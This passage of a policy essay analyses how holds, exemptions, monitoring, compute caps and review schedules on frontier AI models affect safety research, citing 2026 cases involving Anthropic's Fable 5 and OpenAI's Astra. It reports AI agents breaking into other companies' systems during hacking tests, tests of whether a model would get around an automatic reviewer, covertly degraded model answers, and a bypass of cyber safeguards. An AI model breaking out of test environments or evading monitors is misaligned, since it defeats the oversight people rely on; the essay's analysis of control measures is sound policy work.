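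Security research may be an exception. METR (2026) compared public records of discoveries in several fields and found a clear acceleration in finding software vulnerabilities but none in optimising algorithms, even in two series of records that included contributions from AI. Finding vulnerabilities is part of security research and optimising algorithms is part of capability research, so this is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two, and it supports a higher s. However, public records don't include companies' private discoveries, and attackers as well as defenders can use newly found vulnerabilities.

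The two arguments apply to different kinds of safety work. s could well exceed c for security and for small experiments with a clear score, but it is probably lower for work that depends on judging whether a model's good behaviour is genuine. A company's overall s therefore depends on which kind of work is delaying the safety case for its next model.

### The observed range in the formula

The change in safety margin from a hold of D months is D(1/s − 1/c). The table applies this formula to a three-month hold on all research. For s, it uses the lowest and highest medians from the survey. For c, it uses the corrected METR figures, and a value of 1 to represent Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up.

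| Speed-up of capability research (c) | Change in margin if s = 1.4 | Change in margin if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, Google DeepMind in October | −0.9 months | −1.5 months |
| 1.23, METR's low figure | −0.3 months | −0.9 months |
| 1.67, METR's central figure | +0.3 months | −0.3 months |
| 2.14, METR's high figure | +0.7 months | +0.1 months |

For a three-month hold, the results range from a gain of about three weeks to a loss of a month and a half. The worst case is unlikely, because a model that doubles the speed of safety research would probably help capability research at least a little. But even with METR's central figure, the hold could produce either a gain or a loss of about ten days.

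A team that could still use the previous model would lose less than all of these figures suggest. The median survey respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, so a year of improvement in the tools made people about 1.5 times as productive. If that improvement was steady, going back to a model four months older would make s only about 1.15, and a three-month hold would delay safety work by about 12 days. The delay to capability research would shrink too, so the developer would gain less from a correct designation.

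## What two restrictions of 2026 did to research work

Two companies restricted research with a new model in 2026, though no AI company appears to have imposed a three-month hold of this kind. In June, Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help outside users develop frontier models. In August, OpenAI paused some of its internal work with Astra because it could not rule out that the model had a Critical level of hacking ability.

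The two cases are the closest real examples of what a restriction does to safety researchers, although neither came from wrongly judging a model able to automate AI research. Anthropic had judged its model to be below the AI research threshold, and OpenAI's suspicion was about hacking and turned out to be right. Most of the evidence is first reactions and the companies' own statements.

### Weaker answers without a warning

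Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners, but Anthropic added safeguards for general use. The launch announcement listed three kinds of request that Fable would pass to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while telling the user: cybersecurity requests, biology and chemistry requests, and distillation attempts. Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

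A fourth kind appeared only in a 319-page safety document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but the original survives in a forum post, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026). This fourth kind covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the software for a model's initial training, spreading training across many chips, or designing AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but less well, and it would not tell the user that anything had been changed. To weaken the answers, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity, or apply a small amount of extra training.

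Anthropic feared that Fable would help other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also be effective against the companies most willing to break those terms. It later added that it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

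The restriction did not follow from a designation. In the same document, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. A model well below the threshold can still be useful to a rival, so a developer may restrict research with a model it has cleared, and more accurate designations would not prevent that.

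Anthropic's own researchers kept the full model. The company's examples of internal use include translating prompts for safety evaluations and building a pipeline for testing agents. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, thought Anthropic should have done the reverse. In a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, he proposed that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else keeps access. This hold on internal deployment would stop the frontier from advancing. Anthropic's restriction instead aimed to lower c, the speed-up of capability research, for its rivals, but it risked also lowering s, the speed-up of safety research, for everyone outside the company.

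### Researchers who could not tell

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If they sent 0.1 percent of all requests, the restriction would have weakened the answers to about 30 percent of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because companies that train frontier models presumably send far more requests than most customers. Anthropic did not identify the organisations or estimate how many of the affected requests came from safety researchers.

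The forum post's writer discussed the restriction with many friends in safety research during its first 24 hours. Almost none could tell whether it would affect their research, and they were extremely hesitant to use Fable. The post gives Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher, as its public example. According to the post, the code that alignment and interpretability researchers write can look a lot like a frontier developer's, and nearly all of these researchers rely on coding agents.

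This is evidence of hesitation among one person's acquaintances, and no safety team appears to have published an account of a project that the restriction delayed. But hesitation can waste far more time than the restriction. Suppose a researcher saves 20 hours a month by using Fable instead of an older model, and the restriction wrongly catches 1 percent of the work. The researcher loses 12 minutes a month if Fable notifies them of each case and hands it to the older model, but loses the full 20 hours if the restriction applies without notice and they stop using Fable. The 0.03 percent estimate does not count people who avoided Fable.

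A researcher who carried on regardless might have dropped a good idea because a deliberately weakened answer made the experiment look like a failure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that critics also worried about academics who benchmark the model. A low score could mean that Fable was bad at a task or that Anthropic had made it worse. This would have been especially awkward for researchers who study whether models hide their abilities, because Anthropic was now deliberately hiding some of Fable's.

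Anthropic published one relevant test, which counted how often its models refused single requests for help with code that had a clear AI safety purpose. Mythos 5 refused less often than any other model tested, and Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5 but less often than all older models. This is some reassurance that Fable would not refuse to help safety researchers. However, the test counted refusals, and under the original restriction Fable weakened its answers instead of refusing. The test requests also had an obvious safety purpose, while much of a safety researcher's daily work is ordinary training code.

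### The reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics of the restriction included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release. Fable would now pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology. Software that called the model directly would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

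The tradeoff was between visibility and accuracy. Attackers often get around a safeguard by changing a prompt slightly, checking whether it is still caught, and trying again. A visible warning shows them which attempts failed, whereas a slightly worse answer is hard to recognise. ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers, gave this reason for the original design in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Because attackers could not easily probe a hidden safeguard, Anthropic could aim it narrowly and release the model quickly with "very few false positives". A visible safeguard would have to catch a wider range of requests to be equally robust, so Anthropic warned that users would see more wrong flags while it improved the classifiers.

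Anthropic did not publish either rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. In the example above, the researcher would lose only two hours a month even with ten times as many wrong flags, as long as Fable announced them. A researcher who had always trusted Fable would be interrupted more often than before, but could be sure which model had done the work.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 solved 95 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary software bugs, and Opus 4.8 solved 88.6 percent. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a more demanding coding test, Fable scored 29.3 percent and Opus 13.4 percent. A safety researcher with a routine bug would hardly notice being switched from Fable to Opus. One reader of the forum post was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and said the work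 was so good that they could tell only from the notice.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether. One defence of the restriction is that Anthropic might otherwise have released Fable later or not at all, and researchers are better off with a model that gives limited help on a few subjects than with no access to it. This defence is stronger for the visible version, because researchers who distrusted the hidden one gained nothing from the early release.

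### What became of the restriction

Fable's users had little time to try the new arrangement. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

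The suspension in effect cut outside safety researchers off from the model for 19 days. The order also covered foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes, so some of the company's own researchers may have lost access too. Anthropic has not said how many. The suspension also makes it nearly impossible to measure the effect of the earlier restriction, which had been in force for three days, in two different forms, before the suspension began.

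When Fable came back, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that wrongly flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Safety researchers who write a lot of code may have triggered this classifier more often than the one for AI development. Even at launch, safeguards other than the restriction on AI development caused most interruptions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which at most just under 5 percent of sessions involved a switch to Opus. The restriction on AI development, which was still hidden then, caused none of these switches.

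The limit on AI development was still in force in the autumn. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes it as covering a "narrow set" of tasks, with examples including software for distributed training, chip design, and low-level code for certain unusual chips. The list no longer includes building the software for initial training, which was one of the original examples. Anthropic also says that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates were lowest for AI development, biology and distillation. The wrong flags it had warned about in June had apparently become less of a problem, although it published no rate.

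Three details of the system could still make wrong flags a burden for safety researchers. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a harmless question about a folder of training code could trigger one. After a switch, the conversation stays with the older model until the user changes it back, and the same material may then trigger the classifier again. Customers who pay by use are also charged for some requests that Fable refuses.

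Anthropic later extended the restriction to Claude Opus 5.5, which passes flagged requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the restriction should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Opus 5 has no such restriction, so a safety team can still get help with large-scale training code from a recent Claude model, though not from the best one.

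Safety researchers did not get separate access. Anthropic runs two programmes that give vetted users looser safeguards, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, describes both and mentions none for AI safety. The page for the November model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the same two. Researchers who protect software might qualify for the cybersecurity programme, but an alignment team that trains models has no equivalent and can only report a wrong flag and hope that Anthropic adjusts the classifier.

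The lack of a programme may do little harm if wrong flags really are rare, but outsiders cannot check this. Anthropic reported that its new cybersecurity safeguards interrupted users of its coding tool about 60 percent less often per session. It also reported 85 percent fewer flags on harmless basic biology questions. It gave no comparable figure for AI development.

### Why OpenAI paused work on Astra

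OpenAI's restrictions applied to its own staff, so they are more similar to the hold on Heron. But OpenAI paused several things in the summer of 2026 for different reasons, and only one pause clearly followed from a designation.

The first pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it isolated its training systems better, expanded monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, until 28 August.

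The 7 August designation came separately. OpenAI had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out Astra having Critical hacking ability. It paused activities that did not meet its new security requirements, introduced isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted the weights more strongly and monitored every agent that used the model.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | When it resumed |
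|---|---|---|
| Certain frontier training, including some for Astra | Hugging Face incident | After two weeks, at a smaller scale |
| Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Stricter requirements for training after the incident | Main run restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not given | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Internal activities with Astra that fell short of the new controls | Designation of 7 August | No dates published |

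On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

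The precautionary designation was therefore correct, and it put tighter security in place 25 days earlier than waiting for proof would have. But because the suspicion was right, the case cannot show how much a false alarm would hinder safety research or how long one would last. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion by having Astra carry out attacks, and it might have taken much longer to become confident that the model could not carry them out.

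### Safety and security work during the pauses

OpenAI did not announce an exemption for safety research. The rule of 7 August applied to any activity that did not meet the security requirements, whatever its purpose, so an alignment experiment that did not meet them would have had to stop. OpenAI did not say whether any of the paused activities were safety research.

Some safety work on Astra went ahead. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI designed a new test that gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its actions, and looked for ways past its own safeguards. On 7 August it had said it would work with government agencies and selected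 AI safety organisations to test the model, and would recommend security controls to outside testers.

OpenAI needed all of this work to release Astra. Researchers with no part in the release, such as those using the model to study another system, may have waited longer. But OpenAI published nothing about them, and no account of a delayed alignment or interpretability project has become public.

More is known about defenders, the people who find and fix security flaws. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and planned to let more defenders in later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This amounts to a partial exemption for security research, although most defenders had to wait for it. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might slow or stop legitimate defensive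 work. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not publish how often the safeguards interfered with legitimate ones.

The interruptions could also affect safety researchers whose work had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI warned that its monitors might wrongly interrupt unrelated work or long-running agent tasks. A user of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool might be able to review the action and continue, but in software that calls the model directly, the task would stop. An alignment team that left agents running overnight could find in the morning that they had stopped after an hour.

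### How much time researchers may have lost

Neither company published a measure of lost safety work, but the formula for a hold, D(1 − 1/s), gives a rough idea of the scale. The survey figures in the previous section imply an s of about 1.15 for a model four months newer than the one researchers would fall back on. In METR's pilot with Fable 5 and the much older Opus 4.6, s was 1.8.

| Period without the new model | Delay if s = 1.15 | Delay if s = 1.8 |
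|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspended, 19 days | 2.5 days | 8.4 days |
| Astra from first suspicion to confirmation, 25 days | 3.3 days | 11.1 days |

Both rows probably overstate the loss. Safety researchers outside Anthropic could use Opus 4.8, which is better than Opus 4.6, and few can have built their work around Fable in the three days they had it. At OpenAI, Astra was not yet broadly available as a coding agent, and the company paused only some activities. A delay of a few days would also be hard to notice in projects that last months, which may be one reason nobody reported one.

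Researchers who needed the training runs could have lost more. If an alignment experiment depended on training that OpenAI had stopped, an older model could not have replaced that training, and the experiment would have been delayed by at least the full two weeks. The smaller experimental runs still on hold on 1 September might have included some such experiments. The pause also delayed capability research, and OpenAI spent part of the time improving its alignment training, so the safety margin may still have grown.

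The formula also leaves out the people who build the safeguards. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It did not say which teams they came from, so some may have left other safety research.

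## How the design of a restriction changes its cost

A developer that suspects Heron can automate research can stop all use of the model, stop all use except safety research, allow use only under stronger security and monitoring, limit how many copies work at once, or send its researchers back to an older model. If the suspicion is wrong, a safety project might lose three months under one of these restrictions and no time under another.

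### The same three months under five designs

Suppose two of the developer's teams use Heron. The pretraining team, which runs the first and largest stage of training new models, works twice as fast with Heron as it would without AI. The interpretability team has two projects. In one, Heron labels the internal components of a small older model, and the work goes 1.5 times as fast as it would by hand. In the other, the researchers look inside Heron itself for signs of deception.

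The developer restricts Heron for 90 days. If a team would have worked at speed s but works at speed v during the restriction, it falls behind by 90(1 − v/s) days. The table shows this delay for invented figures.

| Design | Assumption | Delay to labelling | Delay to study of Heron | Delay to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hold | Both teams work without AI | 30 days | 90 days | 45 days |
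| Hold with safety exemption | Only the pretraining team loses Heron, and it works without AI | None | None | 45 days |
| Stronger security and monitoring | 15 days without Heron, then slightly slower work | 10 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Cap on agents | A quarter of the usual number, which halves Heron's benefit | 15 days | None | 23 days |
| Older model | Heron's predecessor speeds up labelling 1.4 times and pretraining 1.7 times | 6 days | 90 days | 14 days |

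In the security row, the controls lower the speed of labelling from 1.5 to 1.4 and the speed of pretraining from 2 to 1.8. Research on Heron slows by a fifth because fewer people may handle the model's weights.

A correct designation benefits the developer by delaying pretraining. A mistaken one brings less benefit, but the interpretability team could still lose as much as the table shows, because a model needs little research judgment to label components.

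The best design also depends on which project is delaying the safety case for the next model. Going back to the older model delays the labelling project by less than a week, but it stops the study of Heron for as long as a full hold does.

### Stopping all use

A full hold blocks every use of Heron, including experiments on it. The interpretability team can still do theory, work by hand or study unrelated models. Its great advantage is that it is easy to check. Any running copy of Heron breaks the rule, so an inspector does not have to work out what the copy is for.

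But a mistaken full hold could last a long time, because nobody can use Heron and find that it can't automate AI research. In the example, a full hold adds 15 days to the safety margin if the next safety case is waiting for the labelling project, and removes 45 days if it is waiting for the study of Heron.

Even a strict proposal may stop short of this. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer should file a digital fingerprint of each new version's weights with an auditor. For a fixed number of days, the developer could then use that version only for safety testing. The law would set this period at 10 days at first and might later extend it to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise in swarms of agents, take longer to find.

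The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. One reason annawang gives for allowing this is that developers would otherwise submit fewer versions for testing.

This exemption would protect the study of Heron if the auditor counted it as testing, but not the labelling project, which uses Heron as a tool on another model.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a wait with a similar purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law based on five principles, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Under the proposal, as summarised in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), a company that has trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for internal AI research and development. Amodei compares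 the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The wait would apply to any frontier model significantly more capable than the last, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so no one would have to designate a model. A developer could therefore no longer choose between restricting Heron and clearing it based on a doubtful survey. But every much stronger model would face the wait, including those that cannot automate research. Whether this harms safety research depends on whether safety teams are exempt.

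BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security work can go ahead during the wait. Amodei describes this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The proposed law is less clear. In Parekh's summary, the wait covers using a model to improve the next one, so neither interpretability project would have to wait. Gould and Bostock's phrase, "internal AI R&D", could include both projects. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start on the same framework, so he probably intends the law to have the same exemption. Without it, the law would affect the safety teams at every frontier company each time the company had a much better model.

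Gould and Bostock doubt that the wait would slow AI down much. They simulated it in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the delayed one. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time.

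Being able to fall back on Heron's predecessor also limits the harm to safety research. A 60-day wait would delay the pretraining team by nine days and, if the law had no exemption, the labelling project by four days. The study of Heron would be delayed by the full 60 days, so an exemption for experiments on the new model matters far more than one for using it as an assistant.

### Where safety research ends

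An exemption for safety research works only if someone can distinguish it from capability research, and a lot of work is both. Suppose an interpretability team discovers that training on a certain kind of text gives models inaccurate representations of cause and effect. Safety researchers could use this finding to predict when a model will give dangerous advice, and the pretraining team could use it to choose better training text.

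The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, developed an influential version in 2017 to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. The method later became a standard step in turning language models into products.

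Teams can also stretch the labels. A pretraining team that wants to test a new data filter can truthfully say that it removes dangerous material. Normally people have little reason to argue over whether this is safety research, but during a hold only safety projects can use the best model, so more projects will claim to be safety research. Anthropic could leave work that serves both safety and capabilities out of its figures on safety computing, but an exemption has to either allow or exclude it.

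However, an exemption can be misused a lot and still be better than a full hold. In the example, the exemption adds 45 days to the safety margin, while the full hold adds at most 15. The pretraining team would have to get two thirds of Heron's usual benefit by misusing the exemption before the full hold did better.

Leaks matter even less if the designation is wrong. A full hold on the weaker Heron from the earlier calculations shrinks the margin by three days, while an exemption that everybody abuses leaves it unchanged. The more serious worry is that a capable Heron might corrupt the exempt work, which better labels would not prevent.

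A developer could decide who qualifies by the purpose of their research, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does, or by a list of permitted activities, such as annawang's safety testing. Judging by purpose allows for safety projects that nobody foresaw, but people can easily misdescribe their purpose. A list is easier to enforce but excludes useful work that isn't on it.

The developer could also grant access by person. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on how much someone needs the model, possibly with security clearances. It is simple to check who someone is, but people change jobs. According to Parekh, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving over 100 more. If access depended on a person's team, all of them would presumably qualify, even though few people would know better how to use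 a safety finding to make a model more capable.

Controlling where the results go might work better for research that serves both purposes. The interpretability team could use Heron freely in an isolated workspace, but its code and findings would reach the pretraining team only after a review or at the end of the hold. However, safety researchers would get less criticism from colleagues outside the workspace and would have to wait before using a finding to improve the training of a real product.

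Whoever approves the exemptions should not be responsible for the pretraining team's results. Stix and colleagues propose two bodies inside the company, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, to supervise how the company uses its own models. Forethought wants a responsible outside organisation to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Outside approval would also reassure competitors, who might otherwise take more risks because they assume the company is cheating.

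Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI gave another reason for outside checks at a briefing in September, saying of AI companies, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic now gives outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, employee-like access to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). People with that kind of access could read a random sample of exempt projects and compare the computing power each one used with the amount requested for it.

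The fingerprints in annawang's scheme would do much less to prevent abuse of an exemption, because they would prove which version of a model the developer had filed and when the wait began, but not how anyone then used the model.

### Stronger security and monitoring

The developer can restrict Heron based on the conditions of use rather than the user's identity. It then blocks only the uses that do not meet its security requirements, so most safety research can continue. OpenAI took this approach with Astra in August. That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the pace of the company's work to more secure research environments, wider monitoring of models' written reasoning, and progress in alignment research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes how the company first contains models in isolated environments during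 research, then tests their alignment and watches them closely once its staff use them.

Anthropic has combined conditions of this kind with a partial hold. Amodei says the company delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, "limiting its use while we continued testing" and strengthening its monitoring and controls.

This design does little to delay a capable Heron. In the example, the pretraining team loses 15 days, a third of what it loses in a full hold. The main benefit, which the safety margin does not measure, is that Heron is harder to steal and has less chance to do damage. After a false alarm, the developer can also use the security it has built to protect the next model, whereas it cannot recover the weeks lost to a hold.

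Among the safety projects, the labelling project loses 10 days, while the study of Heron's internals, which needs the weights, loses 30. A rule requiring full safeguards for every use would also block tests that involve switching them off, so the developer would need a separate, well-isolated place for those tests.

The controls can also fail without anyone noticing. Chan said companies had often not applied their safeguards to models used internally. Anthropic admitted in July that Claude models had been running without the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they broke into three companies' systems during tests. Chan also called the AI tools investigators used to review the records of such incidents "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino. If the developer relies on similar tools to watch Heron, it may wrongly conclude that a capable model is safe to use, and may also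 interrupt a lot of harmless safety work.

### Caps on computing power and agents

A cap lets everyone keep their access but limits how much they can use it. The developer might limit the number of Heron agents running at once, or the computing power available for AI research. Safety research then depends on how the developer divides what the cap allows.

Suppose the developer normally runs 1,000 Heron agents, 900 for pretraining and 100 for labelling, and the cap allows 250. If both teams lose the same share of their agents, the labelling project falls behind by 15 days and pretraining by 23. If the labelling project keeps all of its agents, it loses no time and pretraining falls behind by 27 days. If pretraining gets all 250 agents, it still falls behind by 21 days, and labelling falls behind by 30. These figures assume that four times as many agents bring twice the benefit. Protecting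 a small safety team therefore adds little to the larger team's delay.

A company under commercial pressure might not make that choice on its own. Forethought's proposed rule would force it to, by requiring it to use more than twice as much computing power on alignment as on capabilities. The rule counts only computing power used to run models inside the company, not to train them or serve customers. Someone would still have to decide which work counts as alignment.

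A developer can also get around a cap on the number of agents by making each agent think for longer, and a cap on computing power becomes looser as models get more efficient. According to CyberScoop, Amodei is open to limiting the computing power for AI research but is more enthusiastic about blocking training and deployment until the safeguards are ready, because this rewards companies for making their technology safer. A fixed cap doesn't, because it lasts just as long however good a company's safety work is.

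The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the US House of Representatives, would let the government impose limits of this kind. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a federal body called CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". It could also require a specified level of "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and public deployment.

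Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for safety research, and the clauses would affect it in different ways:

- A bound on the growth of capabilities would leave the interpretability team free to use Heron as much as it liked.
- A bound on inputs might count that team's computing power, if CAISI treated alignment work on a new model as part of developing it.
- A demand for human oversight could rule out some automated safety research, such as Wen and colleagues' experiment with nine largely independent agents.
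- Testing before internal deployment would amount to a short hold on every new model. Safety teams would have to wait with everyone else unless the evaluators let them start early.

Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. An order to stop all use of a model would be a full hold, so for the first year and a half the government would have the most restrictive of these tools without most of the more targeted ones.

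### Only older or public models

A developer can also set a general rule about which models its researchers may use. annawang cites the AI Futures Project's idea of letting only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier do or assist with AI research. How much this would slow safety research depends on how much worse the older model is. If a nine-month-old model made labelling only 1.2 times as fast as working by hand, the project would lose 18 days out of 90, three times as many as with Heron's immediate predecessor.

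In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton proposes a different test, under which companies could use a model for internal research and development only after releasing it to the public. Brinton objects to the lag between internal and public models because it hides progress from the public and intensifies the AI race. Using METR's data, Brinton calculates that between late February and late September 2026 Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the company's capability index. Brinton concedes that the rule would not slow AI enough by itself, but expects it to largely preserve companies' revenue and the American lead over China.

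The rule could be an improvement for safety researchers outside the companies. A company that wanted to use Heron for its own research would have to release it, so outsiders would get it just as early. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly warns against delaying a public release without also delaying development and internal use.

The effect could be much worse inside the company. "Internal R&D" would normally include safety research, so the labelling project would have to use the latest public model. The developer might need the results of the Heron study to make Heron safe enough to release, but could not use Heron for research until it had been released. The rule would not work without an exemption for safety testing.

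Some models might never be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at the two companies worry about this. Safety researchers may have the most to learn from such models, and under Brinton's rule they could permanently lose access to them.

Brinton's rule would also make other kinds of false alarms more harmful to safety research. If a developer wrongly concluded that Heron could help someone build a biological weapon, it might delay the public release, and under the rule its alignment team would then lose access to the model too. At present, such a mistake barely affects safety researchers.

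Brinton's rule could instead push companies to release a model too early so that their own staff could use it. They might also release a restricted version and claim that this satisfied the rule. The rule would achieve much less if, for example, releasing Fable 5 entitled Anthropic's researchers to use the less restricted version, Mythos 5.

### Lifting a restriction

A false alarm does less harm if the developer can correct it quickly. For example, the developer can make the designation provisional, set a date to review it, and list in writing the results that would confirm or end it. Anthropic did something similar when it put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

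Suppose Heron's developer reviews a 90-day hold after 30 days and again after 60, and lifts the hold if either review clears Heron. If Heron is weak, each review has an even chance of clearing it, and the hold lasts about 53 days on average. If Heron is capable, each review has a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing it, and the average is about 81 days. The reviews shorten a mistaken hold by more than a third and a justified one by about a tenth.

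Reviewers can do this well only if they learn something new between one date and the next. The developer can help by releasing Heron for one kind of use at a time. The first stage might be tests in isolation, followed by use by the interpretability and alignment teams, then ordinary programming, and finally pretraining. The safety teams get the model back early, and their experience shows how good it is before anyone uses it to build a successor. For example, if Heron needs constant correction as a labelling assistant, it probably can't replace a research staff.

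The developer should also be able to reverse its decision to lift the hold. If a company goes ahead despite a worrying test result, Forethought advises it to revisit the decision every month for six months, measuring the pace of progress each time. The company should also set a new test or trial in advance and pause if the model passes it.

Someone needs the authority to end a hold. If several committees share the responsibility, a weak model may stay restricted because nobody wants to sign the release. annawang's scheme includes a useful emergency procedure. If a harmful model is already causing damage, the auditor can let the developer use one named version early, for that incident only, and a public body must then confirm or revoke the permission. A company could handle suspected false alarms similarly. A named officer could release Heron for a single purpose, such as labelling components,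 and an outside evaluator would have a week to object.

But the easier it is to lift a hold, the more people will press to have it lifted. The pretraining team wants its best tool back, a rival may have just launched a better product, and they can make their case at each scheduled review. Reviewers can favour the convenient answer even without open pressure. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, it followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. If pressure makes reviewers as likely to clear a capable Heron as a weak one, the reviews shorten every hold without correcting mistakes.

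Defenders of reviews can reply that making a hold hard to lift may only move the pressure to the day of the designation. A company that expects a restriction to last for months has a strong reason not to designate Heron on weak evidence, so it is more likely to miss a real capability. It can designate more readily if it knows it can correct a mistake within weeks.

The developer can also make pressure to end the hold early less effective by setting different defaults for different uses. Limits on safety research could expire on the review date unless someone showed a reason to renew them, while the ban on pretraining would continue until someone produced new evidence that Heron was weak. The people with the strongest commercial reasons to end the hold early would then carry the heaviest burden of proof.
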